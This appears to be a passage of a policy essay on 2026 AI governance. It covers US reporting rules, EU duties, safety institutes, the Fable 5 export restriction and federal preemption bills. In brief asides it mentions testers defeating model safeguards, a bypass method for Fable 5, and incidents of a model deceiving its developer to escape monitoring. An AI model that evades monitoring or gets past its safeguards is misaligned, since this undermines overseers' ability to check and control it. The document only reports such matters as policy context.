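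Suppose reporting costs a company $100,000 a year, and a later licensing law would cost it $50 million a year. If reporting makes that law one percentage point more likely, the company's expected cost rises by $500,000 a year, five times the cost of the reports. A company that expects this could reasonably oppose even a very cheap reporting rule. OpenAI's request to limit how BIS used the information would make sense as protection against this risk, though it could also reflect ordinary concern about trade secrets.

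Supporters count the same effect as the main benefit. Bullock called the rule "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models" and argued that the government would need practice deciding what to collect and how to interpret it. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) supported the proposal because it would give the government "critical visibility" into the largest models and clusters. If reports do prepare the government to regulate, people who think regulation would be harmful have a real reason to object. Their objection may be mistaken, but pointing out that the form is short doesn't answer it.

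Reports could also make regulation less likely, for instance by showing that the latest models lack a feared ability. Someone unsure how dangerous these models are can therefore want the information whatever it turns out to be. That is probably the best argument for reporting as a compromise. It appeals less to people who are already sure how dangerous the models are, or who expect officials to notice only the alarming results.

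Some opponents objected to the legal basis of the rule more than to the reports. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Bullock describes an objection from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, that the government should not use an emergency law in peacetime for purposes unrelated to defence production. Bullock thought the rule was legal because the law defines national defence very broadly, but accepted that critics could reasonably call the rule bad policy.

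Congress could remove most of this objection by passing a law authorising the reports, as the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged. A law would also last longer than an executive order. Biden ordered the reports without a vote in Congress, so Trump could cancel the order just as easily.

### Reporting in Europe

The European Union requires more. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the BIS threshold. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties, which are binding whether or not they sign the Code.

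Winter and Bullock describe two documents that the Code requires: a safety and security framework, and a model report that explains how a particular model complies with it. Companies send only some of this material to the European AI Office, which oversees these models. The documents are much more detailed than what California and New York require companies to publish.

This approach helps companies by telling them in advance what a report should contain, whereas BIS would have sent its questions after each notification and could have changed them every quarter. But the European documents probably take more work. Under the BIS rule, a company with no changes to report could have said so in a short message. A European model report has to explain how the company applied its framework to that model.

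The cost also depends on what counts as a new model. Winter and Bullock say it is often unclear whether changing an existing model creates a new one, with all the duties that follow, or just a new version of the old one. A company that updates its model every month might owe one report a year or twelve. The extra burden comes from an unclear definition and does nothing for safety. The AI Act sets duties per model instead of per company, and the AI Office can't change this by itself.

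### What a report is worth

A report is useful to the public only if somebody acts differently because of it. Its expected benefit is roughly

*P*(the report reveals a problem the government would have missed) × *P*(someone then prevents the harm) × the size of the harm.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a year's reports reveal such a problem, a 25% chance that someone then prevents the harm, and the harm would cost $1 billion. The expected benefit is then $5 million a year, compared with the $1.5 million cost that BIS's estimate implies at $300 an hour. The benefit would still exceed the cost if the work took three times as long ($4.5 million), but not if it took ten times as long ($15 million). If the harm would cost $10 billion, the expected benefit would be $50 million, which exceeds the cost in all three cases.

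This supports Winter and Bullock's expected-value argument. But if nobody reads the reports or can act on them, the second probability is close to zero, and so is the benefit, however large the possible harm. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, BIS could have asked OpenAI how it isolated its test agents, and an expert might have spotted a weakness in the answer. The proposed rule wouldn't have let BIS order OpenAI to fix it, but BIS could have warned the company, which might have listened, or told another agency with more power.

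There is little evidence that governments have used reports in this way. When BIS proposed the rule, it described the survey it had already carried out but gave no example of a decision the answers had changed. Winter and Bullock's case for reporting, published in April 2026, relies on the general principle that agencies decide better when they know more. They describe the EU Code's reporting provisions but don't point to anything the AI Office has done with the documents. The principle is sensible, and a new reporting system may need several years to show results, but on this evidence the benefit of reporting is unproved.

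Confidentiality makes the benefit of reporting harder to prove, because outsiders usually can't see the reports and can't tell whether an agency has used them to prevent an accident or left them unread. Without revealing any secrets, an agency could publish each year how many reports it received, how many it questioned, and how often a report led a company to change its safeguards or a government office to change a decision. If reports led to no such changes for several years, even a rule that placed very little burden on companies would be hard to defend.

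## Who gains from AI safety institutes, and what is given up?

A safety institute can test a company's model directly, whereas under a reporting rule officials learn only what the company tells them. A company that provides access gets free help from specialists and can tell its customers that a government has examined its product. Officials get information and practice at testing. The public should get safer models, because the company can repair the flaws the testers find. Nobody has to take part, so the exchange looks like a Pareto improvement.

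### How the institutes get access

Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes in November 2023. The British one started with around £100 million and dozens of researchers, and the American one with $10 million and about a dozen staff, according to Araujo, Fort and Guest's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Neither had regulatory powers, so both needed the companies' consent.

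Before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let the British institute test their newest models before release. Six months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to do so for their latest models. When the testers did get access, they could usually only prompt a model through an online interface, without seeing its training data. Access from at least two companies later improved. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that they had given the British and American institutes documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

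The American institute, now CAISI, relies on written agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The new agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions are useful because testers can't learn much about a model's knowledge if it refuses to answer.

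Neither institute can stop a release, and the public sees only part of what they find. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* says that the British institute doesn't certify any system as safe and keeps some of its methods secret so that companies can't prepare their models for the tests. The institute does publish general findings. Its Frontier AI Trends Report from December 2025 said its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tried.

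CAISI may now publish less. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI was under orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

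Companies can still benefit from tests whose results stay private. When Anthropic defended its model Fable 5 that month, it said the US government, the British institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. It added that no tester had found a method that broadly defeated them (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). This is useful to know, but the total doesn't show how many of those hours were the governments' or what their testers concluded.

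### What the tests can show

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gave three reasons why good test results don't mean an AI product is safe. Developers can game a test, such as by training the model on its questions. They can also change a model after it is tested, and a small change can undo a safety feature. Finally, a product's safety depends on who uses it and for what. A model might answer medical questions well in a laboratory and still harm patients if hospital staff trust it too much.

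The last reason is a good argument for involving regulators who know about hospitals or banks. It matters less for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because that danger is much the same whichever product contains the model. The British institute mostly studies questions like this, so it can do useful work without showing that any particular product is safe.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also argued that testing is only meaningful if the law lets someone block a release. It compared the voluntary system to one in which drug companies set the standards for their own drugs and regulators have no power to refuse approval. The claim about testing seems too strong, because companies will often repair a flaw that is embarrassing or cheap to fix. A power to block matters when safety would be expensive, especially when it would mean delaying a profitable model. In later research,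 the institute took the more moderate view that evaluations are useful but not enough on their own, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

Money also limits what the testers can do. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that well-established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in its last budget, of which CAISI got $10 million (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). Budget slides from NIST (2026) include a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year.

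Even this increase may have losers. The same slides show the budget for NIST's laboratory programmes falling from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. NIST had already lost more than 700 jobs since 2025, including 89 at a laboratory that tests the government's encryption (CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026)). The administration might have made those cuts even without expanding CAISI. But an agency that protects AI testing while its total budget shrinks has to cut other work.

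### Bias, statutory powers and private auditors

In 2024, Araujo and colleagues described three criticisms of the institutes: that they specialised too narrowly, duplicated the work of existing bodies, and were too close to industry. Each criticism suggests something the institutes might have displaced.

The institutes specialised in the dangers of advanced models and gave less attention to problems such as unfair decisions about loans or jobs. They have since become more specialised. According to a note on Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, criticised the British institute's turn towards defence, including a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

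The United States dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute in June 2025, when it became CAISI. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI: two on the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, one on competition with China, one on secure deployment, and one on protection from adversaries. AI companies gain when a government body promotes their products abroad, but this does nothing for a family denied a mortgage because of a biased model.

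It is harder to say whether the institutes took anything away from work on bias. Britain also has universities and research bodies that study bias, and the Edinburgh Futures Institute names several in a criticism of narrow approaches to AI safety. If those bodies kept their budgets, they may have lost some influence over ministers but not the ability to do research. Showing a larger loss would require evidence that the institutes' money or staff would otherwise have gone to work on bias.

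Araujo and colleagues report the worry that voluntary cooperation with industry may reduce the appetite for effective regulation. A tester who depends on a company's goodwill also has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institutes stick to science and leave regulation to other agencies, though they add that an agency that does both might write better rules.

Britain is the better place to look for this effect, because its government had already accepted by May 2024 that it would eventually need legislation. In October 2025 its testers still depended on voluntary access. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, a report from Oxford, calls the cooperative approach "effective so far" and proposes giving the institute more independence from ministers. It treats direct regulation as a separate question. Good cooperation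 may have made a law seem less urgent, but ministers also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, which could have delayed a law even if the institute had not existed. There would be much better evidence that cooperation delayed the law if a minister had cited the institute's good access as a reason to postpone the bill.

Private auditors face a more direct problem, since few can compete with a free government test. The Oxford report proposes offering free evaluations and safety certification to developers who release their model weights. This would help small developers that can't afford an auditor, but it would also take some potential customers from auditors. Anthropic used both government and private testing for Fable 5, so government testing doesn't seem to have replaced private testing at the top of the market so far. An institute could even increase demand for auditors by developing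 and publishing methods that they can copy.

### Testing before rules

The best defence of the institutes is that no rule against dangerous models can work until somebody can tell which models are dangerous. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause partly because its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. A regulator with full legal powers in 2023 would have had the same difficulty and might have blocked harmless models or approved harmful ones. On this view, the institutes make later laws more practical rather than taking their place.

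The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* applies this argument to an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order ruled out compulsory licensing but directed agencies to build a benchmark for measuring when a model becomes dangerous. A compulsory system would need such a benchmark, so the article argues that the order is a sturdier foundation than President Biden's order.

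The Ada Lovelace Institute's drug comparison suggests that regulation can also improve testing. Drug companies help regulators design good measures for clinical trials, and they have a strong reason to provide good evidence because regulators decide whether a drug goes on sale. AI testing might similarly improve faster if companies needed approval. A government can reasonably begin with an institute, but if it waits for perfect tests before legislating, it may wait longer than it needs to.

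Secrecy also weakens the defence, because other regulators, courts and auditors can build on a published test, but most of them can't use a classified one.

### The June 2026 order

The text of the order appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave three departments 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. It would work roughly as follows:

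1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities.
2. The developer of such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

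The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. An earlier version reportedly had a 90-day period, which the administration shortened after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The order gives NIST only a consulting role and doesn't mention CAISI, even though CAISI had signed up three more companies four weeks earlier. This is a new form of the overlap that Araujo and colleagues described. They acknowledge that a second tester may catch what the first misses, but companies might have to prepare the same model for two agencies with different tests.

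On paper, companies would still have given up little under the framework. It was to be voluntary, and the order said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
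| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both models from everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI limits its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions on Anthropic's models |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
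| 3 August | The White House says that the voluntary framework is final but doesn't publish it |

The government never published the Commerce Department's order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the department most likely relied on a 2018 export law, which lets it tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials have often sent such letters about sales of chips to China. This one was broader than any before it because it applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

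An export law was poorly suited to this purpose. By Anthropic's account, officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The restriction depended on nationality, even though an American could use such a method as easily as a foreigner. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, as the University of Surrey explains, so Americans lost access too.

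Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic has an interest in describing the danger as small. But the government published no reasons, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the government had prevented a serious attack or overreacted.

The US government and the British institute had both taken part in testing Fable 5 before its release, but this cooperation had not protected the company. Chatham House adds that the limits on foreign access also applied to safety institutes outside the United States, which reduces what allied governments can learn about the models.

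### Voluntary in name

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system. The think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes this argument most fully. The Commerce Department showed that it could remove a model from the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the limits "bad news". OpenAI then waited for the administration's approval before releasing the model broadly. No law required it to wait, but it would have been reckless for OpenAI to ignore what had happened to Anthropic.

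People with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as, in practice, an involuntary approval system. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, Kristian Stout thought that the order got important things right but warned that it could become gatekeeping that favours established companies.

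This evidence calls for some caution, because the restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days and two companies in one summer are a small sample. The Center for American Progress also writes of an administration "punishing companies for not complying with its requests", which fits Anthropic's case poorly, since the company had worked with the government on testing. The administration and Anthropic were already in a separate dispute over military uses of AI, which may have led to the restrictions, as may a real security concern. Whatever the government's motive, companies that expect trouble if they release a model without permission are in effect under a licensing system.

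That expectation changes what we can infer from a company's participation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government review costs a developer $60 million in delayed sales and gives it testing worth $20 million. The developer would decline if the offer were really voluntary. Now suppose the government might make it withdraw the model, at a cost of $500 million, and that taking part cuts the chance of this from 15% to 5%. The developer then expects to lose $65 million by taking part and $75 million by refusing. It will volunteer, but it would have been $65 million better off without the threat.

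The public may gain more than the developer loses, in which case the policy is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, but nobody outside the process can check this without knowing the terms. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the measures it would use in tests or when companies would start using the framework. It had still not released the document in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, listed basic things the public didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether participating companies can still share their models with foreign governments. The last of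 these could decide whether the British institute keeps its early access to American models.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the administration chooses the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign of this happening, but a company left off the list of partners would have a similar complaint if a rival were on it. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have a model before everyone else.

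Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a list of hacking tests would help developers game them and might help criminals. But officials could keep the tests classified and still publish the rest, including deadlines, the reasons for a restriction and how to appeal. Tech Policy Press proposes a public screening rule, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers would at least know whether the government was reviewing them.

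A formal blocking power might therefore suit companies better than the voluntary system. On the day it withdrew its models, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Companies lobbied for a lighter order in June, and that order ruled out compulsory licensing. A licensing law would at least have given them deadlines, published criteria and a right to challenge a refusal. Another article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system with no basis in statute, but a company that agrees to an informal request has much less to challenge in court.

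## Who bears the costs that the negotiating parties do not?

A company and a government can both gain from a deal that leaves others worse off. In American AI policy, the most important deal of this kind would combine federal safety rules with preemption of state laws. Companies would get uniform rules, and members of Congress could say they had passed a national AI law, but people who relied on the state laws could lose protection.

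### The moratorium of 2025

Congress first considered preemption without federal safety rules. In 2025 its main budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), states could not have enforced laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, although they could have kept laws that promoted AI. Automated decision systems include software that sorts job applications, so the moratorium would have affected many people who had never used a chatbot. Negotiators cut it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

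Companies would have gained years without state rules, while the people those rules protected would have got nothing definite in return. Supporters could still argue that everyone benefits when AI develops faster, but the vote suggests that hardly any senator wanted to defend that exchange. Some of the 99 senators may have wanted a shorter moratorium or a federal law to go with it, so the vote doesn't show that all of them opposed preemption.

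### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed such a law a year later. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The law firm guide DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum describe its main provisions on advanced models:

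- Frontier developers with more than $50 million in annual revenue would publish a report with each new model and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million would also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks.
- CAISI would license independent auditors. Each of the larger developers would have to hire one within a year of the law's passage, and again every six months.
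- CAISI would get a permanent basis in law. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for it, about ten times its recent budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.
- For three years, states could not make or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, which meant anything a developer did before deploying it.

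States could still regulate AI products once they were on the market, but the line between regulating a product and regulating its development is less clear than it sounds. A state could probably require a chatbot to remind children that it isn't human. If a state law required developers to train the model differently, though, a court might decide that the law regulated development.

Trahan's office said the draft would override several state laws, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office said the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

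Those three laws are part of the baseline. The Illinois law was still awaiting the governor's signature in June, but all three states had enacted theirs by October, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal duties closely resembled the state ones, so the public gained only the difference between them from the exchange.

The draft was stricter than the state laws in some ways and weaker in others. Companies would have had to report some incidents even if nobody had been hurt, but they would usually have had 15 days, as in California, instead of the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois. Unlike the state laws, the draft also left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. New Yorkers would have lost the shorter deadline but gained compulsory audits. People in Illinois would have lost the same deadline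 and gained less, since their state's law already provided for audits.

If preemption began as soon as the law passed, up to a year could also have gone by with nobody requiring an audit. The larger developers would then have faced about five rounds of audits before the federal duties expired, since those duties had the same three-year limit as preemption. The matching limits gave the public some protection, because states would regain their powers if Congress did nothing. But Congress could also renew preemption and let the duties lapse.

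### Reactions to the draft

The sponsors presented the draft as good for nearly everyone. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Trahan said that it would protect workers and hold the most powerful systems to account "without smothering American innovation". Scott Peters, a California Democrat who joined in releasing it, was more careful, calling it an encouraging first step and saying he wanted to hear how "the people affected feel about it".

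Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting state AI laws would be a "generational mistake". He objected that the draft national standard would turn the present floor on AI regulation into a ceiling, leaving states unable to respond to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said, "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts." That is close to a Pareto test with existing state law as the baseline, and Steinhauser thought the draft failed it.

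The leaders of two unions, for teachers and flight attendants, gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". That criticism was too harsh, because the draft did offer audits and left most laws on the use of AI in place. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen objected, more practically, that the new duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

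NetChoice, a technology trade group, also objected, saying the audits could put companies' trade secrets at risk. Unions and NetChoice could each be right about their own losses, so opposition from both doesn't prove that the draft was a fair compromise.

The table lists the main gains and losses compared with the state laws that existed or were about to take effect.

| Group | Possible gain | Source | Possible loss | Source |
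|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | One set of rules on development instead of several | DLA Piper | Audits every six months, and exposure of trade secrets | Washington Examiner |
| Small developers | No federal reporting duties below $50 million in revenue | Future of Privacy Forum | Uncertainty about which state laws still apply | Future of Privacy Forum |
| State governments | Their attorneys general can enforce the federal rules | Roll Call | No power over AI development for three years | DLA Piper |
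| Consumers | Audits of the largest developers, whatever state the consumer lives in | DLA Piper | California's summaries of training data | Roll Call |
| Workers | 60 days' notice of a mass layoff in which AI is a "substantial factor" | Future of Privacy Forum | State laws that union leaders expected to protect workers better | Washington Examiner |

Companies would have benefited from preemption as soon as it took effect, but the audits were less certain. They depended on CAISI finding staff and licensing auditors, and on Congress providing the money it had authorised. There may also have been few auditors to license. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that there is not yet a private market for independent checks on AI developers, so the government should do the checks itself at first.

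The gain for state governments was also weaker than it looks in the table. A state attorney general could have sued a developer, but the federal government could have stopped the lawsuit at any time by filing its own.

The table leaves out most companies that use AI, such as a shop with a customer service chatbot. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the requirements for frontier developers would not have applied to such companies. The table also leaves out auditors, even though they stood to gain customers legally required to hire them.

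### The case for one national rule

The best argument for preemption is that developers generally train one model for the whole country. If California requires a company to change how it trains its model, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they don't elect California's legislature. Two states could also make demands that no single model can meet. In their article introducing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines" and that protections shouldn't depend on a person's zip code.

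In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute argues that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it is a "unifying, preemptive statute". Londono says that experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork of rules to be costly and confusing. Consumers as well as companies can bear that cost, because a company that pays lawyers in 50 states may charge more for its product or not offer it in a small state. Small developers are the most vulnerable because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

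This is a serious argument, but it works better as a forecast than as a description of the frontier AI laws. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, warned of a "patchwork of fifty different state laws". By October, three states had passed similar frontier AI laws. Where they differ, a company can often satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. The laws also mostly apply to companies that can afford the paperwork.

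More states may well pass laws that are harder to reconcile. Congress could prevent this with a strict national rule as easily as with a weak one, so the case for uniformity doesn't determine how much protection the rule should give. Londono and Steinhauser could in principle both support a single federal standard stricter than any state's, though many companies would like it less.

### Child safety in exchange for preemption

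The White House was negotiating a different exchange in the same month. Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, describes a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass a federal age-verification requirement, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI-generated copies of their voice and appearance. Senator Marsha Blackburn led the work on the text.

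None of the three measures would require a frontier developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities. That may have been part of their appeal, since the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

The package would have benefited people who cared about online safety while leaving people with other concerns worse off. A singer would have gained protection against fake recordings, and a parent might have gained safer social media. Someone worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks would have lost state safety laws and gained nothing comparable. Free speech groups also objected to the package. With age checks, adults may have to prove who they are before they can read or write online.

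Trades between unrelated policies are normal in Congress, and a package can be worth having even if some people dislike part of it. But if a package's gains in child safety must make up for its losses in AI safety, the people who lose are rarely the people who gain. Such a package could be a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, but it is very unlikely to be a Pareto improvement.

### Can safety rules and preemption be separated?

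Suppose, with invented figures, that federal safety rules make the public better off by 6 and AI developers worse off by 2. Full preemption makes the developers better off by 5 and the public, which loses state protections, worse off by 5.

| Proposal | Developers | Public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules alone | −2 | +6 | +4 |
| Safety rules and full preemption | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Safety rules and 40% of the preemption | 0 | +4 | +4 |

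Both sides gain from the full bargain, so its sponsors could fairly call it a win-win. The public would still much prefer the safety rules alone. In this example, preemption creates nothing and only moves 5 from the public to the developers. If the developers can block any bill that leaves them worse off, Congress has to give them something, but 40% of the preemption would be enough. Anything more makes the public pay extra for rules it could have had for less. (In reality preemption might also save some genuinely wasted effort, and then the total would rise.)

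A warehouse worker who loses the protection of a state law on automated scheduling might be worse off under the full bargain, even though the public as a whole gains 1.

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which kept the audits but narrowed the preemption. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*, it would override state law only on the catastrophic risks that the bill covers, and would leave states in charge of child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because its preemption was too broad, called the new bill "the best proposal (so far)".

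Trahan had an obvious interest in publicising this, but people who still wanted changes agreed that the bill was better. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that it would still preempt state safeguards and gave whistleblowers nowhere to report a violation. Bullock, who argues for cheap measures to prepare governments for AI, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but also listed it as unfinished and expected it to be hard to pass, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*. The same release quotes AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, which wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. This would close the possible gap in audits at very little cost to companies.

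The revision may have left workers worse off. The FRONTIER Act updates only the commerce-related parts of the June draft and apparently leaves out the notice of AI-related layoffs. When negotiators narrow a bargain, they can remove some people's gains along with other people's losses.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to separate the two parts completely. In a letter published by ARI (2026), the coalition called for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, with states free to add stronger rules. Public Knowledge supported the FRONTIER Act but also signed the letter asking for more.

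Senator Maria Cantwell, whose framework Londono was reviewing, had opposed a *weak* federal standard that would override state laws. Her objection leaves room for a compromise in which a federal rule replaces a state rule only if it is at least as strict. Nobody would lose protection, and companies would get uniform rules wherever Congress matched the strictest state. A court or agency would have to decide which rule was stricter, which is easy when comparing reporting deadlines but much harder when comparing different kinds of audit.

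House members were still looking for an alternative in November, when three of them announced an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If a bill follows, whether it lets states go further will show how far its sponsors have separated safety from preemption.

A complete separation is technically simple, since Congress often sets national minimums and lets states exceed them, but it is harder politically. Companies that face only three similar state laws have little reason to accept federal audits unless they get something in return. They might accept more if they expected states to pass much stricter laws, because preemption would then be worth more to them. State laws therefore also help people in other states by giving Congress something to trade. However, preemption also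 loses votes, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter".

### Electricity bills

Some people affected by AI have little connection with either safety rules or state laws. For example, households near a new data centre may share an electricity grid with it. Whether this leaves them worse off depends on what the utility has to build.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year, split equally among 100,000 households, so each pays $1,000. A new data centre uses as much electricity as all the households together and pays half of the fixed costs. If the existing grid can supply it, each household's share falls to $500. If the utility has to spend another $150 million a year on power lines and generators, the total rises to $250 million and each household pays $1,250. Households break even when the new spending is $100 million a year. Above that,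 they lose unless the data centre pays more than half.

A data centre can raise or lower other people's bills, so companies may be right to say that it can lower them. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) discusses a policy paper in which Google makes this point. Google also supports the Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge and has its own Capacity Commitment Framework, both meant to keep data centre costs off household bills.

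In the example, the data centre would keep such a promise by paying $150 million of the $250 million. Households would have trouble checking this, because they can see their bills but not how the utility divided the cost of a new power line. Gondwe asks who will measure the local costs and make companies keep their promises. A state utility regulator could do both by writing the data centre's share into its electricity contract. Even then, a promise about bills wouldn't compensate neighbours for the water and land a data centre uses.

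### Creators who must opt out

Google argues that training AI on publicly available work can count as fair use, which requires no permission under American copyright law. Google also supports tools that let website owners restrict automated use of their pages, so in theory a creator who objects can opt out.

Gondwe points out that this choice is more useful to some creators than to others. A large media company has lawyers and engineers, and can negotiate a licence. A freelance journalist or small publisher may never learn that an AI company has used their work. Even if they do, the model may already have been trained on it, and opting out of future training will not undo that.

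In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues make a similar argument about consent to the use of personal data. The law treats people as well-informed individuals who can look after their own interests, and it takes their consent as permission, but AI systems are too complicated for most people to know what they are agreeing to. Creators under an opt-out system are in an even weaker position, because a company can treat their silence as permission.

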